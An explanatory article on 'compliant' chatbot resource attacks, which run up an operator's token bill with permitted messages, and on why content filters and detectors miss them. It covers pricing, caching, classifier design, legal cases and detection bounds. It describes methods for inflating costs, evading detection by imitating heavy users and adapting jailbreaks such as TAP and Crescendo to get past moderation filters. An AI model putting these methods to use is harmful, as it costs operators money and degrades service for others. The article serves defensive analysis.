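# Chatbot resource abuse that breaks no content rule, and why safety filters miss it

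## What a conversation costs and what a safety filter reads

Chatbot resource abuse means using a chatbot to consume its operator's computing power, money or service capacity. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which read text and write a reply one small piece at a time, using computing power for each piece. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such attacks, distinguishes them from better-known attacks that try to get harmful text or private information out of a model. In resource abuse, the attacker tries to make the model do too much work. The messages and replies can all be polite, lawful and within the operator's content rules, in which case a filter built to find prohibited text will not detect the abuse.

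Understanding why safety filters miss this kind of abuse requires knowing a little about how language models are priced and how content filters work, two subjects that people usually discuss separately.

### Tokens, context and the price of a reply

Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often part of a word, and providers bill by the token. The number of tokens in a text depends on the language, the kind of content and the model. Anthropic's Claude price list, *Pricing*, puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper PDF at about 125,000.

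Before each reply, the model processes its context: the operator's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, any attached documents and the new message. A graphics processor can process these input tokens largely in parallel, but it has to generate the reply one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it and needs another pass through the model. This is much of why output costs more than input, usually five times as much on current price lists. The prices below come from Anthropic (December 2026) and OpenAI's *Flagship models* (October 2026, before the release of GPT-6.2).

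| Model | Input, per million tokens | Input read from cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra (shorter contexts) | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna (shorter contexts) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

To get the charge for a request, OpenAI multiplies each kind of token by its rate and adds the results:

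charge = (input × input rate + cached input × cached rate + output × output rate) / 1,000,000

The same request can therefore cost a hundred times as much on one model as on another. The length of the reply matters about as much. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can write up to 128,000 tokens in one reply. At $50 per million tokens, that reply costs $6.40, while a 300-token reply, a couple of paragraphs, costs 1.5 cents.

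A long reply takes up memory as well as costing money. A model of the usual design stores intermediate results in the processor's memory for every token it has read or written, and uses them to compute the next token. These results take up more memory as the reply grows, and the server can free that memory only when the reply ends. Many conversations share one processor. If its memory has room for 40 conversations of 2,000 tokens each, it has room for only four of 20,000, and other users have to wait or get slower service.

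This can happen without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model launched in early 2025. Its developer had underestimated how much computing each answer would take, and the launch drew so much traffic that it filled the available capacity and disrupted the service.

### Why the model reads the conversation again

A chat model normally keeps no memory between turns, so the application resends the whole conversation with every new message. A short message late in a long conversation therefore costs more to process than the same message at the start.

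For example, an appliance shop might run a chatbot on Claude Opus 5.5. A customer's tenth message is 30 tokens long, but it is sent with 9,000 tokens of instructions and earlier conversation, and the reply is 300 tokens. At full price, the input costs about 3.6 cents and the reply 0.6 cents, so most of the money is spent on text the model has already processed.

Caching removes most of that expense. The provider keeps the results of its earlier processing and reuses them when the next request begins with the same text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, the system then fully processes only what has changed instead of reprocessing the full history on every turn. On Opus 5.5, a token read from the cache costs a twentieth of the normal input price, so the cost of the shop's turn falls to just under one cent.

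Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the conditions on this saving. Storing text in the cache costs 25% more than ordinary input. A change near the beginning of the context makes the cached text after it unusable. By default, stored text expires after five minutes without use, counted from the start of the last request. If a reply takes four minutes to write, the customer has about one minute to answer before the full price returns. An operator can extend the lifetime to one hour by paying twice the input price for storage.

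Caching doesn't lower the cost of output, however. In Anthropic's example, an hour-long coding session on Opus 5.5 with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs $0.58, including $0.08 for running time. When 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the total falls to $0.428, but the output still costs $0.30, so its share rises from about half to 70%. If the shop's chatbot wrote 10,000 tokens where 300 would do, the reply would cost $0.20 with or without a cache.

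### Reasoning tokens

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The user often sees none of it, or only a summary, but these reasoning tokens cost as much as visible ones. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem's difficulty. In the guide's sample usage record, a request of 75 tokens produced 1,186 tokens of output, of which 1,024 were reasoning. That customer pays for about seven times as much text as appears on the screen.

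An operator can cap the total, but OpenAI warns that if the model reaches the limit while still reasoning, the operator may pay for the input and the reasoning without receiving a visible answer. Reasoning can also add to the cost of later turns. Recent Claude models keep earlier reasoning in the context by default, and Anthropic counts it as input when the model reads it again. The GPT-5.5 guide, by contrast, describes a system that discards reasoning between turns.

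### Who pays

Who pays for a conversation depends on how the user reaches the model. When a business puts a chatbot on its website, the business usually holds the account with the model provider and the visitor pays nothing. Anthropic, for example, bills these customers for actual usage and offers no free tier to businesses and developers who connect to its models directly. The business therefore pays for every token a visitor causes the chatbot to read or write, including reasoning that neither of them sees. The provider earns money from those tokens but still has to find the capacity to produce them.

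A business that runs an openly available model on its own or rented processors pays for the machines rather than for each token. Excessive use slows its service or requires it to rent more machines.

When a provider runs its own chatbot, it bears the cost of the replies. People on a free plan pay nothing, and subscribers on a fixed monthly fee pay the same for a long reply as for a short one until they reach any limit the plan sets. Users pay for the needless work they request only when they are billed for their own tokens. An attacker has little reason to run up that bill unless the account belongs to somebody else.

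### How a content filter handles a message

A content filter is the system of rules and classifiers that blocks prohibited text entering or leaving a chatbot. Its main part is usually a safety classifier, a model that scores text for prohibited content. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis in partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA, describes the common arrangement, in which one check runs on the user's message before the main model responds and another runs on the reply. Some products use only one check, partly because each adds delay and expense.

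Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in 2025 and which anyone can download under Meta's licence, is a widely used classifier of this kind. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* lists its 14 categories:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
- defamation, specialized advice (financial, medical or legal), privacy and intellectual property
- indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, and sexual content
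- false information about elections, and abuse of code interpreters

That last category covers replies that help someone attack through a code interpreter, a tool that lets a chatbot run programs. Its description mentions denial of service, meaning attacks that make a system unavailable, but none of the 14 categories concerns how long a reply is or what it costs.

Suppose the appliance shop uses Llama Guard 4 to check both customers' messages and the chatbot's replies, and a customer asks for a comparison of the warranties on three washing machines. The software first builds a prompt for the classifier. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows that this prompt contains an instruction to check for unsafe content, the list of categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess only the last message. The classifier outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories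 that the message violates. A question about warranties violates none of them, so the software passes it to the main model. The software then checks the model's reply the same way, as the last message, and sends it to the customer if the verdict is again "safe".

The classifier's verdict is based on a probability. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes how to obtain it for the previous version, Llama Guard 3. The probability that the classifier assigns to the first token of its answer is treated as the probability that the text is unsafe, then compared with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a message that scores 0.03 passes and one that scores 0.9 does not. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, a 2026 paper on fast classifiers, calls moderation "a bounded labeling decision" and gives as examples whether an input is harmful and whether the model complied or refused.

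OpenAI's free moderation service does the same job with 13 categories. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category and an overall flag, and it scores the user's message and the model's reply separately. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives "how to shoplift" as an example of a phrase in the "illicit" category. The operator decides how to respond to a high score, and OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. One ready-made filter, documented in Mozilla.ai's *openai moderation*, rejects a text if OpenAI has flagged it or if its highest category score exceeds a set threshold.

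Some newer classifiers let operators write their own rules. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) accepts a custom policy in plain language in place of the standard list, so the shop could use it to forbid topics such as tax advice. The classifier still judges a prompt, an optional image and a reply, and it doesn't receive usage records or bills.

The order of the steps also affects cost. An input check can block a message before the main model runs. An output check comes later, and when a chatbot displays its reply as it writes, OpenAI delivers the moderation scores only after the reply is complete, when the operator has already paid for it.

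### Detection rates, false alarms and signatures

Any detector, whether it checks text or bills, can miss an attack or flag honest use. The detection rate (also called recall) is the share of attacks it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest use it flags.

In a hypothetical day, the shop's chatbot has 10,000 conversations, and 100 of them are attempts to run up the bill. The shop flags every conversation in which the model writes more than 5,000 tokens. This rule catches 80 of the 100 attacks, a detection rate of 80%. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 honest conversations, a false positive rate of 2%. Of its 278 flags, 198, or about 71%, are honest conversations. With 10 attacks a day instead of 100, that share would be about 96%. Because attacks are rare compared with honest use, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

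The published figures for text classifiers are worse than the shop's. On Meta's in-house test of English replies, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. Meta averaged these figures over the first 13 categories, so they leave out code interpreter abuse. NVIDIA ran its own classifier on three sets of material that it assumed to be entirely harmless and reported false positive rates between 0.1% and 6%. The spread suggests that the rate depends heavily on what people send.

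A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest users. Artificial Analysis suggests that a clinical tool should prioritize catching everything, while a consumer chatbot should prioritize leaving harmless messages alone. *TRACE* (2026), a test set for classifiers, reports both the false positive rate and the share of unsafe content that a classifier passes as safe.

The shop's rule works as well as it does because very long output is an attack signature, which is a feature of the detector's input data that is more common in attacks than in honest use. In the example, very long output appears in 80% of attacks and 2% of honest conversations. The word "please" would not be a signature if it appeared in 60% of both.

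A detector can use a feature as a signature only if it receives that feature. *TRACE* tests classifiers on a model's reasoning as well as on prompts and replies, which requires access to the reasoning. A shop that builds its chatbot on OpenAI's models can see in its usage record how many reasoning tokens each reply took, but OpenAI does not release the reasoning itself, so the shop cannot run its own text classifier on it.

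## What counts as an attack made only of permitted messages

A compliant attack is a conversation in which the operator's content rules permit every user message and every chatbot reply, but the user's purpose is to consume the operator's computing power, money or service capacity. Anyone with the transcript and the rules can check whether the messages and replies are permitted. The transcript may not reveal the user's purpose, because a very thorough customer can send the same messages and cost the operator just as much.

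### The visitor who keeps asking

An undated blog post, *Let's burn some Tokens!*, describes how someone could attack a shop's chatbot this way. A visitor asks about a type of product, then asks for a list of everything available with full specifications. The visitor next asks for a comparison of the pros and cons, customer reviews, and a summary of the conversation so far, then starts again with another type of product. A real customer might make any of these requests. The author planned to write software that would play this visitor but had not yet done so, so the post has no measurements to support its argument that the attack would work.

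The cost is easy to calculate, though. According to the post, asking for a summary forces the model to process the whole conversation again. In fact every message does that, because the application resends the conversation. Suppose the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) take up s tokens, each message u tokens and each reply r tokens. On turn k, the model reads the system prompt, k messages and k − 1 earlier replies. Adding this up over n turns gives:

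total input = n(s + u) + (u + r) × n(n − 1)/2

total output = n × r

The n(n − 1)/2 term in the first formula makes input grow roughly with the square of the number of turns. The table uses a 1,000-token system prompt, 50-token messages and 950-token replies, at illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

| | 5 turns | 40 turns | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
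| Input tokens | 15,250 | 822,000 | 54 times |
| Output tokens | 4,750 | 38,000 | 8 times |
| Cost without caching | $0.12 | $3.04 | 26 times |
| Cost with caching | $0.09 | $0.84 | 9 times |

Without caching, a 40-turn conversation costs 26 times as much as a five-turn one. On the 40th turn, the model reads 40,050 tokens to answer a 50-token message. That turn alone costs 13 cents, more than the whole five-turn conversation.

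Caching removes most of this effect. The last row applies the caching terms of Claude Opus 5.5 to the illustrative prices. The cost then rises almost in proportion to the number of turns, and output makes up about two thirds of the 40-turn bill. But if the visitor always replies after the stored text has expired, the shop pays the 25% storage surcharge on the whole conversation each time with no saving. The 40 turns then cost $3.65, so a slow, honest reader can cost the shop four times as much as a fast attacker.

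The choice of model affects the cost even more. At Claude Haiku 5.5 prices, the same 40 turns cost about 10 cents without caching. The post's estimate of several dollars per conversation is for models that reason at length before answering, and it is plausible for those.

One visitor who costs $3 does not threaten a business. But if 100 of the shop's 10,000 daily conversations ran to 40 turns and the rest to five, that 1% would account for about a fifth of the bill without caching.

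### Denial of wallet

Security researchers use the term "denial of wallet" for an attack that harms its target by running up its bill. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (Dorsett, Mann and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to 2008, when the related term "economic denial of sustainability" appeared. Cloud companies had begun adding computing power automatically as demand rose and charging customers for what they used. A flood of requests that would once have knocked a website offline could now leave it running and produce a large bill.

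Most of this research concerns serverless computing, in which a cloud company runs a customer's program on demand and charges for each run. *Denial of Wallet* (2021) defines the attack as the intentional, mass and continual triggering of such programs, resulting in financial exhaustion. It also describes a variant, the "leech", which sends requests slowly enough to pass for real traffic. In its example of a motive, a company secretly inflates a young rival's usage. The rival pays the bills, then borrows and invests to serve what look like new customers, until the false traffic stops.

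That story is hypothetical, and so is much of the research. In 2021 there were no publicly recorded attacks. Four years later, Dorsett and colleagues still found few detailed reports, which they attributed to companies not disclosing attacks and often not recognising them. Simulations have shown that requests sent every few seconds for a month could add hundreds or thousands of dollars to a bill. Nobody knows how often this happens to real companies.

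Some chatbot requests cost much more to answer than others, so an attacker can rely on the number of requests or on the cost of each one. *Cost Harvesting*, from MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, describes attackers who send many simple queries or a few demanding ones to raise the victim's costs. MITRE's *Excessive Queries* adds that the simple queries may be "otherwise normal". The shop's visitor uses some of both methods, since the requests are ordinary but the conversation makes each one more expensive than the last.

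MITRE has a separate entry, *Denial of AI Service*, for floods of requests meant to degrade a service or shut it down. The same conversation can run up the bill of an operator who pays by the token or degrade the service of one who runs the model on its own machines. A usage limit can turn the first harm into the second. As *Denial of Wallet* points out, the limit protects the budget but may leave honest users without service once an attacker has used up the allowance. Both harms fall within the definition of a compliant attack.

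### Should purpose or effect decide?

There is a good case for dropping the third condition and defining the attack by its effect, because an operator can measure tokens and dollars without guessing what a stranger wants. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) takes this approach in testing how readily models write far too much. It uses "overflow" for excessive text that a model writes in answer to ordinary-looking requests, whoever sends them. It mentions students misusing a chatbot for homework, curious people testing a model's limits, and people trying to drive up costs. This definition makes sense for testing models, because the same request produces the same excess text whatever the reason behind it.

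Resource use alone is a poor definition of an attack because an operator would have to set a limit, perhaps 20 turns or 5,000 tokens. That limit would label some honest customers as attackers for asking one more question, and it would miss attackers who stopped just short of it. MITRE and *Denial of Wallet* both avoid this problem by including intent in their definitions.

England's High Court of Justice dealt with much the same problem in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006). David Lennon, a teenager whose employer had dismissed him, used a program to bombard the company with emails. The judgment gives the number as about five million in one place and half a million in others. His lawyer argued that an email server exists to receive emails, so the company had consented to each one and therefore to all of them. The lawyer added that if the number made the difference, nobody could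 say which email was the first unlawful one. A lower court had already dismissed the charge.

The High Court sent the case back, and its two judges gave different reasons. Mr Justice Jack relied on Lennon's purpose. He reasoned that a householder lets visitors walk up the path and post letters but does not consent to "having his letter box choked with rubbish". He said the court should look at Lennon's conduct as a whole, and that even the first email was unauthorised because Lennon meant to disrupt the company from the start. Lord Justice Keene relied on the quantity and effect of the emails. He thought a company may be taken to accept emails it merely doesn't want, but not emails sent in a quantity and at a speed likely to overwhelm its server.

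The two tests give different answers for the shop. A 40-turn conversation does not overwhelm the system, so under Keene's test the shop might be taken to have accepted it. Under Jack's test it had not, if the visitor came only to waste money. Jack also suggested judging what Lennon knew by considering what answer he would have expected if he had asked permission first. A visitor who asked the shop, "May I question your chatbot for an hour in order to run up your bill?" would expect a refusal. The analogy is imperfect because most of Lennon's emails bore the false name of a manager at the company, which Jack treated as a further reason why they were unauthorised, and a compliant attack needs no such deception. Lennon was later sentenced to a curfew, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported.

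European data protection law also gives more weight to purpose than to the number of requests. It allows authorities and companies to refuse "excessive" requests. One man had sent the Austrian data protection authority 77 similar complaints in 20 months. According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2026), the EU's Court of Justice held that the number alone did not make them excessive, and that the authority had to establish an abusive intention. In another case, according to DLA Piper (2026), the court held that even a person's first request for their own data can be excessive if they make it to create grounds for a compensation claim. These rulings protect people's legal rights, however, and nobody has a legal right to unlimited answers from a shop's chatbot.

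Purpose is therefore a better test than effect of whether someone is attacking, though effect is the better measure of how much the attack matters. One way to test for purpose is to ask whether the user would still want the replies if they cost the operator nothing. The thorough customer would, because they want a washing machine, but the attacker would have no reason to continue.

An operator can seldom determine a user's purpose from a single conversation, but it doesn't always need to. A shop can end a conversation after 40 turns because it has become too expensive, without accusing anyone of anything. It does need evidence of purpose to ban an account, report an attack or count the attacks it has suffered.

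### Other kinds of misuse

Several better-known forms of misuse resemble a compliant attack in some way. They differ in what is wrong with them.

| Conduct | What happens | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant attack | A user makes permitted requests in order to consume resources | Purpose |
| Jailbreak | A user words a request so that the model breaks its own rules | Content |
| Prompt injection | Someone plants instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page | Content |
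| Split harmful request | A user gets prohibited information through a series of innocent-looking questions | Content, once someone joins the parts |
| Machine-optimised string | A program searches for odd text that makes the model misbehave or write at length | Content, purpose or both |
| Use of a stolen account | A thief does ordinary work on somebody else's account | Identity |
| Runaway script | A faulty program keeps sending requests | Volume |

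The split request is the most similar in form, since each message looks harmless on its own. But its messages add up to something prohibited, which a reader can find by reading the whole conversation. The 40-turn shop conversation contains nothing prohibited even when read in full, only information about household appliances.

Some of these categories overlap. According to MITRE, attackers can also use planted instructions to make an AI system waste resources. In that case the planted text causes the waste, and the user may be innocent. A machine-optimised string can also waste resources. MITRE's *Resource-Intensive Queries* mentions "sponge examples", inputs that maximise a model's energy use and delay. If such a string breaks no content rule and produces a harmless reply, it meets all three conditions for a compliant attack. But it is gibberish, so it looks odd in a way that the shop visitor's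 questions about washing machines don't. Feiglin and colleagues studied plain-language requests with no optimised text and no instruction to ignore the rules.

Someone using a stolen account may send only messages that are part of ordinary work, but the account's owner gets the bill. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes thieves who take saved logins and access keys from infected computers. The thief usually wants the model's answers and isn't trying to waste computing resources.

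### Three hard cases

A student asks a chatbot for 1,000 algebra exercises. At 60 tokens each, they total 60,000 tokens and cost $0.90 at the illustrative output price, nearly eight times the cost of the five-turn shop conversation. The student may never look at most of them. The request is wasteful, but it isn't an attack, because the student wants exercises and would be just as happy if they cost nothing to produce. The same request would be an attack if the sender wanted only to run up the operator's bill, though the two messages could be identical.

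A protester who objects to a company's conduct asks its chatbot for endless product comparisons to waste the company's money. This meets all three conditions. The protester's ultimate aim is political, but the protester intends to achieve it by using up the company's resources. Calling this an attack does not settle whether it is justified or lawful, and courts have reached different results in comparable cases.

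Hoven's *Pulte Homes, Inc. v. Laborers' Int'l Union of N. Am* describes an American case from 2011. After a construction company fired a worker, a labour union urged its members to "fight back" with calls and emails, and used an automatic dialler to increase the number of calls. The messages filled the company's voicemail and email systems, and customers had trouble getting through. The appeals court held that the union had not accessed the systems without authorisation, because the company let the public contact it by phone and email. But the court allowed the company to pursue a claim that the union had intentionally damaged its systems. The campaign could therefore be unlawful even though the individual calls were permitted.

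A German court was more lenient about a 2001 online blockade of Lufthansa's website, which activists organised to protest against the airline's part in deportations. About 13,000 people took part, according to EDRi's *Frankfurt Appellate Court says online demonstration is not coercion* (2006), and Lufthansa mostly coped by renting extra bandwidth, so part of the harm was financial. The court overturned an organiser's conviction for incitement to coercion. According to Fuchs's *Internet Demonstration Does Not Constitute Violence* (2006), it reasoned that the protest's main objective was to influence opinion. The ruling settled only whether the blockade counted as coercion, which German law ties to violence or threats. The activists had plainly set out to burden the company's servers.

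A protester who uses the chatbot to complain, by contrast, wants someone at the company to read the complaint, and the cost is a side effect. Many campaigns mix the two aims, as the union's apparently did, so the answer to the question about free replies may differ from one participant to another.

The third case is a program that goes wrong. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts an incident from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. A financial company had given an AI agent, a model that acts through other software, the job of correcting its accounts. The agent failed to fix a corrupted entry and kept trying. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid requests and ran up about $50,000 in charges, with no attacker involved. This was the company's own agent, but a customer's faulty program could do the same to a shop's chatbot.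 The shop would be right to cut the program off, but nobody intended the damage, so the case would not meet the third condition. If the program's owner noticed the problem and kept it running to hurt the shop, it would become an attack.

### What the terms of service add

Content rules govern what messages may contain. Terms of service, the contract between an operator and its users, can also restrict how people use the service, so a user can breach them without writing any prohibited content.

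Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes a case that depended on such terms. Developers found that the ordering chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle would also write code. One of them, Rob Dezendorf, connected it to a coding program so that others could use it for free. CX Foundation (2026) reports that Amazon's shopping assistant has had similar trouble with unrelated requests. These users aren't carrying out a compliant attack, because they want the code and would be just as happy if it cost the company nothing. MITRE likewise separates "resource hijacking", in which people take computing power for their own purposes, from cost harvesting.

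Chipotle's terms forbid users from altering its services, except as reasonably necessary to use them "for their intended purpose". Legal experts told Gizmodo that this might give the company grounds to sue Dezendorf, although damages would be hard to quantify. They thought using a free public chatbot this way was highly unlikely to count as criminal hacking.

A clause like Chipotle's might not apply to the shop's visitor, who alters nothing and asks about the shop's own products, which is what the chatbot is for. To forbid the visitor's conduct, the shop would need a term against deliberately burdening the service or against using more than a stated amount. Enforcing the first would require proving the visitor's purpose. The second is easier to enforce, but it also applies to a customer who really wants to compare every washing machine.

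## Why a filter that reads text cannot see the attack

The claim that text filters cannot detect a compliant attack has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is about existing safety filters. A filter trained to separate prohibited text from permitted text would be wrong to flag a compliant attack, because the attack's text is permitted. The strong version is that any detector that works from the text, even one retrained to look for resource abuse, fails to the extent that attackers write what honest users write.

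The weak claim follows almost directly from the definition of the attack. The strong claim takes some mathematics, and it is easy to overstate.

### The filter's own standard

To train a safety classifier, developers collect messages and replies, label each one as safe or as a violation of some category, and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. A question about washing machines is labeled "safe" whoever sends it, so a perfect classifier would pass every message in the shop visitor's 40-turn conversation. If a classifier flagged one, its developers would treat the flag as a false positive and try to train the classifier not to repeat it. Improving the classifier therefore doesn't help it catch compliant attacks, and may make it catch fewer, because it flags fewer messages by mistake.

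In practice, a filter designed for another purpose may catch more of these attacks than this reasoning suggests. In *SHIELD*, Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2026) tested a general harm filter, which uses a language model to judge whether a text is harmful, on several kinds of resource attack. On fluent requests for very large tasks, it scored 87.6 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. By comparison, a filter that flags everything scores about 67 when attacks and honest messages are equally common.

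One likely reason is that "harmful" is a looser standard than a list of 14 categories, so a language model may decide that an absurdly large task counts. Another is that the honest messages in the test came from collections of school maths problems, multiple-choice questions and short programming exercises, which look little like the attacks. The weak claim is secure for a filter with a defined list of prohibited content, but less secure for a model that has to decide what harm means.

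### Why jailbreaks are easier to catch

Filters have an advantage against jailbreaks because a jailbreak succeeds only if the model writes something its rules forbid. An output filter can look for that text even when the request looks innocent.

Most earlier studies tested jailbreaks on models without filters. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) added six filters, five that could check both the request and the reply and one that checked only the request. They ran ten published techniques against seven models, using 417 harmful requests in ten categories. Nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter. One technique, TAP, uses a language model to rewrite a request repeatedly until the target model complies. It succeeded 98% of the time against the open model Mistral-7B with no filter. Llama Guard missed 8% of the TAP attempts,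 and OpenAI's o3 model, used as a filter, missed 1%.

Another technique, Crescendo, starts with harmless questions and works up to a harmful one over several turns, so it is the closest of the ten to the shop visitor's conversation. Without a filter, it succeeded in 43% of attempts against GPT-4o, but Llama Guard missed only 4% of attempts. Llama Guard flagged the input in 95% of attempts. It flagged only 11% of the replies, partly because more than half of the attempts had failed and left little to find. The harmful aim had to appear somewhere in the text, whether in the input or the reply.

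PromptGuard flagged nearly every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless request in a comparison test, so its flags don't separate jailbreaks from harmless requests. Llama Guard and o3 did much better, with false positive rates of 6% and 14%. The harmless test requests were deliberately close to forbidden subjects. One asked for a tutorial on how bomb technology had evolved, which is much easier to mistake for a violation than a question about spin speeds.

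Attackers can also adapt to a filter. Xin and colleagues changed TAP so that it kept trying until the reply also got past OpenAI's moderation filter. Its success rate with the filter in place rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% with no filter, so most of the protection disappeared once the attacker could test against the filter. Filters still make an attack take more work, as they conclude, since the adapted version needed about two thirds more rounds of rewriting on average.

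In every successful jailbreak, the filter passes a reply it should have blocked. Developers can collect those replies and train on them. When an attack breaks no content rule, the filter is correct to pass the replies, so developers have no such mistakes to train on.

### A limit on every detector

An operator could respond by training a new detector on examples of resource abuse. Research on telling AI-written essays from human ones can help show the best such a detector could do. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes the two sources of text as lotteries. In the shop's case, one lottery draws honest conversations and the other draws attacks. Both can draw the same conversation, though perhaps with different probabilities, and the detector has to guess which lottery produced it.

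The following invented figures sort the shop's conversations into three kinds and compare honest customers with two attackers.

| Kind of conversation | Honest customers | Careless attacker | Careful attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short enquiry | 60% | 20% | 55% |
| Comparison of a few products | 30% | 40% | 32% |
| Long comparison of many products | 10% | 40% | 13% |

Suppose the detector has access only to the type of each conversation. If it flags both kinds of comparison, it catches 80% of the careless attacker's conversations and wrongly flags 40% of honest ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. If it flags only the long comparisons, it catches 40% and wrongly flags 10%, a gap of 30 points. No rule can produce a gap of more than 40 points. The same two rules produce gaps of only five and three points against the careful attacker.

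The largest possible gap is the total variation distance between the two lotteries, which is 0.40 for the careless attacker and 0.05 for the careful one. The distance is 0 when attackers and honest users are equally likely to produce any given conversation, and 1 when they never produce the same conversation.

The general argument works the same way with complete transcripts in place of three kinds of conversation. Let A(t) be the probability that an attack produces transcript t, and H(t) the probability that an honest conversation does. Let f(t) be the probability that the detector flags that transcript, which is always 0 or 1 for a simple rule. Summing over all possible transcripts gives:

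detection rate = Σ A(t) × f(t)

false positive rate = Σ H(t) × f(t)

detection rate − false positive rate = Σ [A(t) − H(t)] × f(t)

Flagging a transcript that is more common in attacks increases the last sum, and flagging one that is more common in honest use reduces it. The best a detector can do is flag every transcript of the first kind and none of the second. The sum then equals the total variation distance:

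total variation distance = ½ × Σ |A(t) − H(t)|

The factor of one half is there because the probabilities in each lottery add up to 1. Wherever attacks are more common on some transcripts, they must be less common by the same total amount on others, and the sum counts both. The result is the first bound:

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) gives an example that applies directly to the shop. If the distance is 0.05 and the operator accepts a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 6% of attacks. On a day with 100 attacks and 9,900 honest conversations, the best possible detector would catch six attacks and wrongly flag 99 honest conversations.

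Schnell expresses the same limit as an error rate. When attacks and honest conversations are equally common, the lowest possible average error is half of 1 minus the distance. At a distance of 0.05 that is 47.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Better algorithms and more training data can bring a detector closer to the limit but not past it. No stricter limit could be based on the distance alone. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), which derived an earlier limit of this kind for AI-written text, constructs a case in which a detector reaches it exactly.

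A detector's measured gap also sets a minimum for the distance. The shop's rule about replies of more than 5,000 tokens caught 80% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2% of honest conversations, so the distance there was at least 0.78. When Xin and colleagues tested Llama Guard on requests without any jailbreak, it caught 96% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones, so the distance between those two sets was at least about 0.90. PromptGuard's gap was zero.

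An operator whose detector misses most attacks can't conclude that detection is impossible. As Garland points out, a classifier may do badly because the two kinds of text are alike or because it is a poor classifier.

### What hiding costs the attacker

To do damage, an attacker has to make requests that use a lot of compute, and those conversations tend to have more turns, longer replies or harder questions than ordinary ones. This is the main objection to the strong claim that a filter that reads text cannot detect the attack. If damage always changes the text, an attacker who writes exactly what honest customers write does no more damage per conversation than they do.

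The objection is right, and the same mathematics shows how much room it leaves the attacker. The inequality behind the first bound holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, and the probability of a flag is only one example. Suppose no session can cost the operator more than C. A session's cost divided by C is then also between 0 and 1. If ε is the total variation distance between attack and honest transcripts, the average of that fraction can differ by at most ε between attacks and honest use. Multiplying by C gives the second bound:

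average cost of an attack session ≤ average cost of an honest session + ε × C

If honest sessions average $0.05, no session can cost more than $3, and ε is 0.05, the average attack session can cost at most $0.05 + 0.05 × $3 = $0.20.

An attacker could get close to this limit by behaving exactly like an honest customer in 95% of sessions and running the bill up to $3 in the other 5%. The average comes to just under 20 cents per session. The shop could flag every session that reached $3, but that would catch only one in 20 of the attacker's sessions.

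The table applies both bounds to attackers who hide with varying degrees of care, assuming the honest average stays at $0.05 under either cap.

| Distance ε | Most attacks a detector can catch, with 1% false positives | Highest average attack cost, $3 cap | Highest average attack cost, $1 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | $0.08 | $0.06 |
| 0.05 | 6% | $0.20 | $0.10 |
| 0.20 | 21% | $0.65 | $0.25 |
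| 0.50 | 51% | $1.55 | $0.55 |

An attacker who wanted to cost the shop $10,000 and didn't care about detection would need about 3,300 sessions at $3 each. At a distance of 0.05, the same damage would take at least 50,000 sessions. Lowering the shop's cap to $1 would raise that minimum to 100,000 and reduce the damage even if the shop never identified an attack.

The second bound assumes that a given transcript costs the same on average whoever sends it. Hidden reasoning fits this assumption because it depends on the text the model receives, not on the sender's motives, but the assumption can fail when cost also depends on timing. With caching, the 40-turn shop conversation cost $0.84 when the visitor answered quickly and $3.65 when the visitor always waited for the stored text to expire. An attacker could copy honest customers word for word, wait longer between messages, and cost the shop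 over four times as much. A cap on the actual cost would still limit the damage.

### Customers who resemble attackers

Both bounds compare attackers with honest users as a whole, but an attacker can choose to imitate the honest users who consume the most resources.

Suppose 3% of the shop's customers compare products very thoroughly, and their sessions average $1. An attacker imitates only this group, staying within a distance of 0.05 of them. This attacker stands out from customers in general, so the shop could catch most of the attacks with a false positive rate of around 3%. But nearly all of the false positives would be thorough customers.

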